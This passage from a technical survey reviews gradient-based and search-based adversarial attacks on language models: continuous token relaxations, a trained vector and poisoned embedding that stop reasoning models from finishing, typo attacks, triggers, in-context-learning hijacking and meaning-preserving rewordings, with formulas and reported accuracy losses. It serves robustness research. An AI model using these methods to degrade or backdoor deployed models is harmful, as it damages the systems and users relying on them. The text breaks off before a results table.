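Here $i$ is the position, $j$ is the token, and each $g$ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. With this noise, the probability that a token has the largest value of $\Theta + g$ equals its softmax probability. The temperature $T$ controls how closely the mixture resembles a real draw. If the sums for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the mixture at a temperature of 1 is about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.2, the first token has 99.3%, so the mixture is almost a real token. As $T$ approaches zero, the mixture becomes an ordinary draw. Softmax always gives valid probabilities, so the attacker can change $\Theta$ freely without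 a projection step.

For classifiers, Guo and colleagues used a margin loss in place of the logarithm:

$$\ell = \max\Big(z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k + \kappa,\; 0\Big)$$

where $z_k$ is the model's score for label $k$ and $y$ is the correct label. The loss reaches zero once some wrong label leads by $\kappa$, for which they tried values of 3, 5 and 10. That lead leaves some slack for whatever the attack loses when the mixtures become text. Everything in the calculation is differentiable, so they could also add penalties for unnatural wording and for drifting from the original meaning.

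The search starts close to the original text. At each position, every entry of $\Theta$ is zero except the one for the original token, which is 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 30,000, that gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%. After 100 steps, each averaging over 10 random mixtures, the attacker draws up to 100 real texts and stops at the first one the model misclassifies. The attacker may need several draws because the search lowered the loss of the mixtures, and some of the real texts it made probable do not fool the model.

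When Guo and colleagues converted the attack's results to text and split that text into tokens again, about 2% of the tokens changed. They measured accuracy after the conversion and found that the conversion made little difference to it. GBDA is more limited by its table's fixed number of positions, which lets it replace tokens but not add or remove them.

### Projecting onto the simplex

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, adjust the probabilities directly. An ordinary gradient step can make some of them negative or push their sum away from 1, so each step ends with a projection onto the simplex:

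$$\pi_{t+1} = \Pi_{\text{simplex}}\big(\pi_t - \alpha \, \nabla_\pi L\big)$$

The projection subtracts the same amount $\psi$ from every entry and sets any negative result to zero, with $\psi$ chosen so that the remaining entries add up to 1. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, derivatives of 1, 0 and −2, and a step size of 0.5. The gradient step gives 0, 0.3 and 1.2, which add up to 1.5. Subtracting 0.25 and setting the negative entry to zero gives 0, 0.05 and 0.95, so one step moves nearly all the probability to the third token.

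These exact zeros are useful because a mixture of a few tokens is closer to real text than a mixture of thousands. In one run on Falcon-7B-Instruct, a chat model, the number of tokens with nonzero weight at each position fell from about 65,000 to about 10.

Geisler and colleagues add a second projection that limits how evenly a mixture is spread over tokens. They measure the spread with the Gini index, $1 - \sum_v \pi_v^2$, which is zero for a single token and close to 1 for an even mixture of very many tokens. If the index is over the limit, the projection moves the mixture away from the uniform mixture, then returns it to the simplex. For example, with a limit of 0.3, the projection changes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which has an index of 0.62, to (0.78, 0.22, 0), which has an index of 0.34. A second round gives (0.82, 0.18, 0), which meets the limit.

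After every step, the attacker also takes the most probable token at each position, runs the model on the resulting text, and keeps the best text found so far. This tests the actual text the attack will use, but requires one more forward pass per step.

The method can also change the length of the text. Each token gets a number $m$ between 0 and 1 that controls how much the model's attention layers, which pass information between positions, can use that token. At zero, the token has no effect and the attacker can delete it. On Vicuna 1.3 7B, a chat model, variable length lowered the mean loss from 0.092 to 0.085, and adding the limit on spread lowered it to 0.078. The standard errors are around 0.01, so neither gain is clear. Geisler and colleagues credit most of the improvement over GBDA to the relaxation itself.

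### Multiplying instead of adding

Biswas and colleagues avoid the cut to zero. Their method, exponentiated gradient descent, multiplies each probability by a positive factor and divides by the total:

$$\pi_v^{\text{new}} = \frac{\pi_v \, \exp\big(-\eta \, \partial L / \partial \pi_v\big)}{\sum_u \pi_u \, \exp\big(-\eta \, \partial L / \partial \pi_u\big)}$$

The product of two positive numbers is positive, and the division makes the sum 1, so the result is always valid. Here is one update with the same three tokens and derivatives as before and a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.5.

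| Token | Old probability | Derivative of the loss | Factor | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 1 | $e^{-0.5}$ = 0.607 | 0.303 | 0.264 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0 | $e^{0}$ = 1 | 0.300 | 0.262 |
| Third | 0.20 | −2 | $e^{1}$ = 2.718 | 0.544 | 0.474 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 1.147 | 1.000 |

The third token gains the most probability because raising its probability lowers the loss. The second token's derivative is zero, but its probability falls slightly because it is divided by a larger total. This update leaves the first token at 26%, whereas the simplex projection removed it.

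Biswas and colleagues prove that the basic update converges to a point where no small change lowers the loss further, if the loss is smooth and the learning rate is small enough. The proof does not cover the version they ran, which uses Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the size of each step. It also applies to mixtures of tokens rather than to the actual text an attacker needs.

This update never removes a token, so Biswas and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the mixture at each position toward a single token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the largest probability at that position. It is 0.75 for the mixture in the table and would be 0.05 if one token had 95%. They gradually increase the penalty's weight during the search. As in the simplex method, the attacker rounds to the most probable tokens after each step and keeps the best text.

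### What rounding loses

A mixture can have a low loss when none of the tokens in it do. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label the film review "negative". With "terrific" in place of "superb" the loss on that label is 1.9, with "stunning" it is 1.1, and in both cases the model still answers "positive". Half of each gives the embedding (0.6, −0.25), and the loss there might be 0.1, which means that the model gives "negative" a probability of 90%. The attack looks finished, but it fails whichever word the attacker picks. (The losses are invented.)

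A mixture can have a lower loss than any real token in it because the loss is not a linear function of the probabilities. If it were linear, the half-and-half mixture would have a loss of 1.5, and no mixture could do better than its best token. A text model is trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, so training does not directly constrain its behavior between them, and a search that follows the gradient will find points there that happen to give a low loss. With 20 positions, the attacker has to round 20 mixtures to real tokens, and the search tuned each mixture to work with the other 19 unrounded.

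When an attack changes embeddings only within a small bound, rounding usually restores the original text. A larger bound lets the embeddings reach other tokens, but rounding may then move them far from the point where the attacker measured the loss.

Lower temperatures, limits on spread and penalties on undecided mixtures all reduce the gap without removing it. Geisler and colleagues found that the simplex method could take many steps to find a better text even while the mixture was improving. Biswas and colleagues report that the rounding error stayed large when they used the limit on spread. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) identifies the final conversion to tokens as the bottleneck of continuous methods, since it discards precision gained during the search. The attacker can also round earlier, as in PEZ (2023), which converts to real tokens before every run of the model and so never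 measures the loss of a mixture.

### One vector that keeps a model from finishing

Zhang and colleagues met the rounding problem in an extreme form. Their targets were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and their goal was to stop the model from ever reaching an answer. They placed a single trained vector before the question. Training raised the probability that the model would write "Wait" or "But" whenever it had just ended a sentence:

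$$J(e) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{j \in P} \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{t \in W} p(t \mid e, \text{question}, a_1 \dots a_j)$$

Here $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are the tokens of a worked solution, $P$ is the set of positions where it has a full stop or question mark, and $W$ is the set of hesitation words. The training data came from 20 hard mathematics problems with 100 model-written solutions each. Training changed only the vector, which did not have to stay near a real token.

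With a continuous vector placed in front of each problem, the attack made R1-Llama, a reasoning model with eight billion weights, reach its 4,000-token limit on all 50 grade-school math problems. Without the vector, the model reached the limit on 2% of the problems and wrote 921 tokens on average. The vector also raised the average time per problem from 26 to 103 seconds.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary, the loss typically went back to where it had been before training. They tried several remedies:

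- Adding random noise during training, to make the vector tolerate the shift that rounding causes. Training still succeeded when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times the spread of the embedding table, but the rounded version failed.
- Rounding every 300 steps and then continuing. The loss jumped each time, and the jumps did not shrink.
- Measuring "nearest" in other ways, compressing the embeddings before rounding, and using ten vectors instead of one. Ten vectors recovered faster after each rounding, but the jumps remained large.

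They also trained two such vectors separately and tested points on the line between them. The loss was low near both ends, so small shifts in either vector did little harm. Rounding the points to the nearest real tokens made the loss high along the entire line, because even those tokens were too far away. Text with the same effect may still exist, since the nearest tokens need not be the best ones, but the vector was little help in finding it.

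Zhang and colleagues then changed the model by overwriting a rare token's embedding with the trained vector, so that typing the token triggers the effect. Across four reasoning models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights and three sets of mathematics problems, every attacked run reached the 4,000-token limit, compared with 0% to 14% of normal runs. Instructions to reason briefly did not help. When they raised the limit to 20,000 tokens for two of the models, 93% to 100% of attacked runs still reached it. These results measure the effect of tampering with a model before someone else deploys it, which NIST's taxonomy would count as poisoning rather than evasion. Only the earlier test on R1-Llama measures an attack on the input alone, and that attack requires an interface that accepts vectors.

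### Is it faster than searching through tokens?

The original papers all report that continuous methods are fast, but their experiments cover small or old models and measure computation differently. Geisler et al. and Biswas et al. tested prompts that models normally refuse, though the optimization works for any target text.

| Method | Models tested, and when | Cost reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax (Guo and colleagues) | Classifiers built on GPT-2, XLM and BERT, 2021 | About 20 seconds per example, similar to BERT-Attack, a word-replacement attack that uses no gradients |
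| Simplex projection (Geisler and colleagues) | Vicuna 1.3 7B for speed, with two Falcon 7B models in other tests, 2024 | 28.2 steps per second, compared with 29.3 for Gumbel-softmax and 0.3 for GCG |
| Exponentiated gradient (Biswas and colleagues) | Five open chat and base models of about seven billion weights, 2025 | Shortest run time of four methods for the same number of steps, with GCG the slowest |

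The simplex method takes 94 times as many steps per second as GCG, but each GCG step achieves much more because it tests hundreds of candidate texts and keeps the best. Geisler and colleagues report that the simplex method reaches the same result up to ten times faster. They attacked 25 prompts in parallel and divided the time among them, so their figure is more relevant to testing a model on a whole dataset than to attacking a single question. Biswas and colleagues compare methods at equal numbers of steps, which favors any method whose steps take little compute. They had to write their own version of the simplex method because its code was not public.

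The advantage mostly disappears in later comparisons that gave each method the same amount of computation. *Claudini* tested how well each method could make five open models output random token sequences. GCG and the simplex method had almost the same average loss (4.43 and 4.44), while Gumbel-softmax did far worse (11.01). However, the strongest optimizers that the AI agents designed for that task build on a relaxation that gradually forces mixtures toward single tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked 14 methods on four newer models with 8 to 26 billion weights, and Gumbel-softmax and PEZ again trailed GCG. Their ranking did not include the simplex or exponentiated methods.

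Both comparisons require an exact string, which is harder than the task Guo and colleagues designed their method for, changing a classifier's label. In that task, the attacker starts from a real review or news item, may need to replace only a few words, and can use any text that makes the classifier rank a wrong label first.

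## How small are the changes, and does the right answer stay the same?

An attacker may need to replace only a few words to make a classifier mislabel a review, but the number of words replaced is a poor measure of how much the text has changed. For images, the usual measure is the largest change to any pixel, but text has several measures, and a change that is small by one can be large by another.

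### One typo, several sizes

Suppose someone leaves a letter out of the film review and types "The acting was suprb". The simplest measure of the change is edit distance, the number of characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, which is 1 here. But one word in four has changed, or 25%, which is over the 15% limit that *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark of attacked texts, set for attacks on words (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021).

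A one-letter typo is a larger change when measured in tokens. If the vocabulary contains "superb" but not "suprb", the tokenizer might split the misspelling into "su", "pr" and "b", so one missing letter replaces one token with three. An extra letter can also split a word. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is a single token but "asssembly" becomes "ass" and "sembly", and the latter is a rare token that may confuse the model. Typos alone can do enough damage to serve as an attack, and Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built one in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*.

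The number of tokens an edit changes depends on the tokenizer. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers, which use between 1.14 and 4.40 tokens per English word. ByT5 uses the most because it reads each byte as a token, so deleting an English letter removes one token and leaves the rest unchanged. The ByT5 model was substantially more robust to changes in spelling and formatting than models with standard tokenizers.

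Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a reference language model. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})\right)$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the reference model gives a token after reading the ones before it. Fluent text has a low perplexity and nonsense a high one. If the four tokens of the original review have probabilities of 0.05, 0.01, 0.2 and 0.02, its perplexity is 27. If the three pieces of "suprb" have probabilities of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.05, the perplexity rises to 86. (The probabilities are invented.)

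Two other measures compare vectors. Sentence similarity uses a separate encoder to turn each text into one vector, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Distance in embedding space compares the attacked model's own input embeddings. This works for embedding attacks, which keep the number of vectors fixed, but the typo replaces one vector with three. Even the same letters can be far apart in embedding space when they are split differently. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) reports a cosine of only 0.21 between "assignment" and the same word split into "assign" and "ment".

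None of these measures shows whether the correct answer has changed. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares a question that asks for p in 24 = 2p with one that has 3p instead. The two questions differ by one character and score as similar in meaning, but the answer changes from 12 to 8.

| Measure | "superb" becomes "suprb" | "24 = 2p" becomes "24 = 3p" |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 1 | 1 |
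| Tokens (assumed splits) | 1 removed, 3 added | 1 replaced |
| Perplexity | Rises from 27 to 86 in the invented example | Should hardly change, since both are ordinary equations |
| Correct answer | Same | Different |

### Every accuracy figure assumes the same correct answer

Researchers score an attacked model against the original question's answer, so their figures are right only if the attack preserves the label, meaning the altered text has the same correct answer.

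In an earlier example, a model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly and an attack made it get 20 of those wrong, a success rate of 25%. If the changes to 8 of those 20 questions also changed the correct answer, only 12 of the errors are real and the rate falls to 15%. The true rate may be higher, because a stricter search might have found changes that fool the model on some of those 8 questions while keeping the correct answer the same.

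A change that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label, but either can change without the other. Replacing "superb" with "decent" changes what a review says but leaves it positive. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a task of sorting passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label.

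Asking people to answer the altered question directly tests whether the right answer has stayed the same. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) also has people label unaltered texts. They make mistakes on those too, so only the additional errors on altered texts count against the attack. The test doesn't work for embedding attacks that never convert the altered embeddings back into text, because people have nothing to read.

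### Editing the question or adding to it

Changing a single word inside a question can change the correct answer. Adding text before or after the question leaves the original wording intact, so the correct answer normally stays the same, but the result often looks odd. Wang and colleagues include attacks that add random web addresses or a phrase such as "and true is true", and they treat these as valid without asking people to check them. They don't use these attacks when the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, because adding text to one question might change the correct answer.

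Added text can also change the task. If the attacker puts "Respond falsely:" in front of the equation, the question is intact, but a model that gives a wrong answer is following instructions. Liang and colleagues call this a trivial attack. Additions therefore must not contain instructions or facts that bear on the answer.

Researchers disagree about whether a question with a meaningless addition is still equivalent to the original. Sharma and colleagues accept a suffix of up to three tokens because it adds no information, but they warn that the results are not strictly comparable with those for rewordings. The automatic check in *SECA* rejected 96% to 98% of the questions to which GCG had added a nonsense suffix. Nonsense after an exam question does not change its answer, so a model that then gets it wrong has made a real error, though one that few ordinary users would ever trigger.

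### What people found in older attacks

Morris and colleagues audited two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier gives the wrong label. Neither attack uses gradients, but both limit word swaps by embedding similarity, as HotFlip does.

| Check | How Morris and colleagues judged it | TextFooler | GeneticAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Ten people per example rated, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning | Average 3.28 | Average 2.70 |
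| Grammar | A grammar checker counted errors before and after | More errors in 50% of examples | More errors in 32% |
| Suspicion | People guessed whether a text was real or computer-altered | Right 69% of the time, with 50% expected by chance | Not tested |

A rating of 4 meant the person agreed that the meaning was the same, and both averages are below 4. In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, and a human reader's might too. The wording of the survey also matters, because, as Morris and colleagues warn, people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

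Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits to make a new version, TFAdjusted. It raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required at least 0.98 between whole texts, and rejected any swap that added a grammatical error. The average meaning rating rose to about 4. Against BERT classifiers on five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Nearly all of this drop came from the similarity limits. When they removed only the limit on word similarity, the success rate rose to 53–87%, but removing only the grammar check raised it by less than two percentage points.

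TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's because it had looser limits, not a better search. Under identical limits, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often, 12.0% to 10.6% in the strict setting.

To build Adversarial GLUE, Wang and colleagues ran many attacks on five standard language tasks and filtered the results. They first dropped examples that fooled one of three related models but not the other two, then those that changed too much of the text. Five people labelled each remaining example, and it passed if at least four chose the original label. For five attacks that change words, each step removed the following shares on average:

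| Task | Did not fool all three models | Too many words changed | Fewer than four people agreed | People agreed on a different answer | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 62% | 16% | 8% | 4% | 10% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 41% | 39% | 9% | 5% | 6% |
| The same task on a smaller dataset (RTE) | 56% | 21% | 7% | 6% | 10% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 64% | 19% | 9% | 3% | 5% |
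| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 51% | 34% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

In *Adversarial GLUE*, people rejected between 53% and 71% of the adversarial examples they read, and in 18% to 31% of cases they agreed on a different answer. Some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with the attacks, because the same pool of workers scored only 80% to 89% on unaltered examples. The abstract says around 90% of the examples change the meaning or mislead people, but the breakdown does not support that figure, since most of the rejected examples never reached a human reader.

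TextBugger, which misspells important words, changed the right answer least often on all five tasks, in 0.5% to 3.2% of its examples. CompAttack, a white-box method that searches in embedding space and combines typos with word swaps, changed it in 3% to 11%.

### SECA: searching only among rewordings

Liang and colleagues build the limits into the search instead of filtering afterwards. Their attack, SECA (Semantically Equivalent and Coherent Attacks), rewords a multiple-choice question $x_0$ to make a chosen wrong option $y^*$ as probable as possible:

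$$\max_x \; \log P(y^* \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{SE}(x, x_0) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; x \in \mathcal{X}$$

$\text{SE}$ stands for semantic equivalence. It equals 1 only if the two questions entail each other and have the same correct answer, and the new question keeps the original's meaning, adds no information, and leaves out nothing essential. $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of coherent questions. In practice, Liang and colleagues assume that anything their rewriting model produces is coherent, and afterwards check whether its perplexity under GPT-2 exceeds 60. "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" is a valid rewording of the equation question.

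The search uses no gradients:

1. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, writes three rewordings of each of the three current candidates.
2. The attacker runs the target model and keeps only the rewordings that make the wrong option more probable than the best question so far.
3. A stronger model, GPT-4.1-Mini, compares each of these with the original question and discards any that fail one of the five criteria. This is the feasibility check.
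4. The three best questions, old or new, go into the next round, for up to 30 rounds.

The attacker needs score access for step 2 because the search compares probabilities. Liang and colleagues tested 347 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, using only those where every target model gave the correct option the highest probability. An attack succeeded if, at least once in 30 tries, the model chose a wrong option and backed it with a false or unfaithful explanation. The comparison with GCG used subsets of 218 questions.

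| Model | Original question | SECA | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48% | 80% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64% | 81% | 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10% | 37% | 1% |

These figures don't measure lost accuracy, because the models sampled their answers at random and, given 30 tries, Llama-3-8B failed at least once on 64% of even the unaltered questions. With a single try, its failure rate across 16 subjects ranged from 2% to 13% on the original questions and from 21% to 40% on the reworded ones. For GPT-4o-Mini, a commercial model, the single-try rates rose from at most 2% to between 3% and 34%.

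GCG did worse than no attack. Liang and colleagues explain that its starting suffix made the wrong option much less probable and that the search never fully restored that probability. They also gave GCG only 32 candidates per step, compared with 512 in the original GCG experiments, so the table is weak evidence of what a full GCG search could do.

### What the limits cost, and who checks them

Requiring an attack to preserve meaning leaves fewer texts to choose from, and checking the meaning takes computation. SECA needed about two minutes per question, or 8 to 16 hours of GPU time for 100 questions. It can use a language model as judge because it proposes only nine rewordings per round, while GCG tests far too many candidates to check each one this way. When Sharma and colleagues adapted GCG to reword questions, they used BERT to propose words that fit the context, filtered the results by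 sentence similarity, and used the judge only at the end. Such a search can spend all its steps on a reworded question that the judge then rejects.

The judge also makes mistakes. When Liang and colleagues compared their feasibility check with two human annotators, the check accepted every rewording that the annotators accepted. But one annotator rejected 23% of the rewordings that the check accepted, and the other rejected 32%. These percentages are rough, because the published figures fit a sample of only 52 rewordings, of which the check accepted 31. If these rates held for successful attacks, roughly a quarter to a third of SECA's successes would use a question that a person would not call equivalent to the original.

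The true share could be higher, because the search tends to select rewordings that the judge wrongly accepted. A rewording that changes the question can easily make a wrong option more probable, so it is likely to rank near the top if the judge accepts it. One published sequence starts with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" and ends with "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" The final version drops the word "wild", which could matter if another option were a cultivated plant.

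Liang and colleagues report a semantic equivalence error of zero for SECA, but this result was almost guaranteed because they measured it with the same model that had filtered the candidates during the search. Sharma and colleagues provide a more informative, independent human check in their 2026 comparison of attacks at different levels of access, for which two people reviewed 150 examples. The reviewers' agreement with the automatic judge on equivalence, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68 and 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

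## How much accuracy do models lose, task by task?

Attackers with access to the target model's weights have reduced news classifiers' accuracy from 95% to below 10%. They have also cut a chat model's score on school mathematics by more than half with eight typos, and reduced another model's accuracy on questions about images from 72% to nearly zero. The size of each loss depends on what the attacker may change and whether the original answer is still correct after the change.

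### Film reviews, news and inference

The oldest figures come from attacks with triggers, short strings that an attacker puts in front of every input. Wallace and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier built on a recurrent network, a design that was common before those used in today's language models. Without a trigger, the classifier labelled 86.2% of positive film reviews correctly. Adding one word lowered that to 46%, three words to 29.1%, and ten words to 13%. A different three-word trigger, optimized on negative reviews, lowered accuracy on those from 86.6% to 23.6%.

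Natural language inference gives a model two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Wallace and colleagues put one word in front of the hypothesis and reported the five most damaging words for each correct label. For one of their models, the results were:

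| Correct label | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with one added word |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% | 0.03% to 1.5% |
| Neutral | 84.6% | 0.5% to 6.1% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% | 73.3% to 80.4% |

The near-total loss on entailment overstates the harm, because the model may be right to change its answer when some of the trigger words are added. Two of the five words are negations, which can make a hypothesis that followed from the premise contradict it. Two others describe emotions, and if the premise doesn't mention how anyone feels, the longer hypothesis no longer follows. Wallace and colleagues also link the trigger words to known biases in the dataset, which let a model guess the label from particular words in the hypothesis.

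Another attack targeted reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by picking out words from a paragraph. The attacker chose a wrong answer in advance and added a trigger containing it to the paragraph. A deliberately simple model then gave exactly that answer to 48% of "who" questions and 32% of "why" questions. These figures exclude any other mistakes the trigger caused.

Guo and colleagues fitted a separate attack to each input, using the relaxation with Gumbel-softmax. They attacked three language models that they or others had trained further as classifiers, with 1,000 inputs per task:

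| Task | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry (DBPedia) | 99.2% → 5.2% | 99.1% → 7.6% | 99.2% → 7.1% |
| Topic of a news item (AG News) | 94.8% → 6.6% | 94.4% → 5.4% | 95.1% → 2.5% |
| Sentiment of a business review (Yelp) | 97.8% → 2.9% | 96.3% → 3.4% | 97.3% → 4.7% |
| Sentiment of a film review (IMDB) | 93.8% → 7.6% | 87.6% → 0.1% | 93.0% → 3.0% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 81.7% → 2.8% or 11.0% | 76.9% → 1.3% or 8.4% | 84.6% → 7.1% or 10.2% |

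The two figures for inference apparently refer to attacks on the two sentences of a pair.

The attack penalized changes of meaning but had no fixed limit on the number of tokens it could replace. The similarity between the original and altered texts averaged at least 0.8 in nearly every test, but similar texts can have different correct answers. In one published example, the premise says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official values, and the hypothesis says that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum. The attack changed "no" to "varying", and the model's answer switched from contradiction to entailment. A careful reader would probably no longer call it a contradiction either. Guo and colleagues measured similarity automatically and did not ask people to relabel the altered texts, so some of the accuracy losses in the table may come from texts whose correct answer changed.

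### Altering the examples instead of the question

A developer can show a model how to do a task by putting a few labelled examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) added a few tokens to each example and left the review the user wanted classified unchanged. They used a search similar to GCG to find tokens that would make the model label any review "positive". The attacker in their scenario is a dishonest publisher who supplies both the model and the prompt.

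The search used only two reviews, and Zhou and colleagues then tested the resulting prompts on 1,000 others. The newest model they attacked was LLaMA-3.1-8B, from 2024, with these results on film reviews from SST-2:

| Examples in the prompt | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.8% → 93.4% | 86.0% → 73.4% | 90.4% → 83.4% |
| 4 | 89.2% → 99.2% | 91.6% → 8.2% | 90.4% → 53.7% |
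| 8 | 97.4% → 100% | 81.0% → 0.0% | 89.2% → 50.0% |

With eight altered examples, the model called every review positive, so it got all the positive reviews right and all the negative ones wrong. Its average accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Quoting only the drop on negative reviews, from 81.0% to 0.0%, would make the attack seem about twice as damaging as it was. Under the same attack, GPT2-XL, an older model, assigned every news item to technology, one of four topics, and its average accuracy fell from 63% to exactly 25%. LLaMA-7B's average on the news items fell from 81% to 46%.

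Zhou and colleagues conclude that a prompt with more examples is easier to attack, but more examples also give the attacker more places to add tokens, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Adding unaltered examples to the prompt helped only partly. Placing them before four altered examples raised accuracy on negative reviews from 8.2% to 41.8%.

Work from 2026 on these tasks adds little about direct gradient attacks. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lowered accuracy on inference to 2% within 20 queries, but it did not use gradients. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) used gradients to choose token swaps on models including GPT-2, but it measured the change in output probabilities rather than the loss of accuracy.

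### Typos in mathematics and exam questions

A model that works through a problem step by step has more chances to go wrong than one that picks a label. In an example from Gan and colleagues, "year" became "yar" and "has" became "haas". The model then reversed the relationship between the number of novels this year and the number last year, and every later step built on that mistake.

Their attack makes typos one at a time:

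1. The attacker computes the loss on a fixed sentence, "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question", and its gradient at each word of the question.
2. The words with the largest gradients go on a shortlist, since the loss is most sensitive to them.
3. To make a candidate, the attacker draws a word from the shortlist at random, then a letter in that word, then a typo. The typo can be a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space.
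4. The attacker makes a batch of such candidates, runs the model on all of them and keeps the one with the lowest loss.
5. The edited question becomes the starting point for the next typo, and the attacker repeats the process until the question has the desired number of edits.

The attacker can use the gradient to choose where to make a typo, but not which typo to make. A misspelling often splits a word into several tokens, so GCG's estimate for token swaps doesn't apply, and the attacker has to run the model to compare typos.

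The attack can succeed even if the model doesn't produce the fixed sentence. Gan and colleagues chose that sentence because it suits any question, and because making it more likely should steer the model away from a good answer. They scored the model's answers in the usual way, so their accuracy figures count both wrong numbers and refusals to answer as errors.

They attacked four chat models on the exam questions of MMLU and on two other sets: GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems written in words, and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The attack left the instruction to think step by step and any worked examples unchanged. The figures below give accuracy with no edits, one edit and eight edits:

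| Model | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7% → 38.6% → 19.2% | 50.0% → 46.8% → 34.6% | 54.6% → 51.1% → 42.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9% → 38.7% → 23.1% | 42.4% → 40.6% → 31.3% | 53.5% → 51.7% → 41.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 27.3% → 21.8% → 10.6% | 35.7% → 32.2% → 23.3% | 35.1% → 31.6% → 27.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 15.1% → 11.2% → 4.6% | 29.6% → 24.7% → 16.4% | 34.1% → 30.3% → 22.6% |

After eight edits, Mistral-7B gave 56% fewer correct answers on GSM8K, 31% fewer on BBH and 22% fewer on MMLU. Part of the difference arises because MMLU is multiple choice, so a model that guesses still gets about 25% right, while a guess on GSM8K is almost always wrong. Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 29.6 points above guessing to 17.7 points above it, a loss of 40% of its lead. Llama2-7B started only 10 points above guessing, so its accuracy would drop by only about 10 points even if the attack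 reduced it to guessing. Accuracy may also fall more on mathematics because misreading one quantity makes the answer wrong, while a reader can often answer an exam question without understanding every word.

Of the edited words, 48.9% were nouns, and extra spaces were the most common typo. In mathematics problems, the attack often edited words such as "many", "total" and "each", which indicate what to calculate. Typos in random places lowered accuracy much less. The edited questions also lowered the accuracy of other models.

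Gan and colleagues argue that people would hardly notice the changes, because the edited questions overlapped with the originals by over 80%. High overlap doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stayed the same, though most of the published examples, such as "szfe" for "safe", are easy to read. Their MMLU figures also vary within the paper. The main results give Mistral-7B 54.6% on unedited questions and 44.8% after four edits, but a second table gives 56.6% and 48.3%. Differences of two or three points on that test therefore mean little.

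These four models date from 2023 and early 2024, and their clean accuracy was low. In a September 2026 test, a model with only 1.5 billion weights solved 77% of a sample of GSM8K problems, nearly twice Mistral-7B's score. The typo results show how fragile an earlier generation of small chat models was, but we can't use them to estimate how many more questions typos would make a current model miss.

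### Models that reason in vectors

A latent reasoning model keeps its intermediate steps as vectors instead of writing them out as text. It reads the question, produces a vector, feeds that vector back in as if it were the next token's embedding, and repeats this a few times before it writes the answer:

$$h_i = f_\theta(x,\, h_1, \dots, h_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $h_i$ is the $i$-th vector, or latent token. These models typically use about ten latent tokens, while a written solution might take hundreds of ordinary tokens, so they answer faster and cost less to run.

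Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested whether this shortcut makes models easier to attack. They used GCG to find a short prefix for each mathematics problem, with the goal of making a chosen wrong answer more probable than the correct one:

$$\max_{\text{prefix}} \; \big(p_{\text{wrong}} - p_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

The attack added a prefix of three or five tokens and left the problem unchanged. The search ran for 30 steps with 40 candidates each, for a total of 1,200 candidate runs per problem, compared with 256,000 in a full search with the original GCG settings.

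The results on 300 problems from GSM8K were as follows. The attacked figures are averages over three runs.

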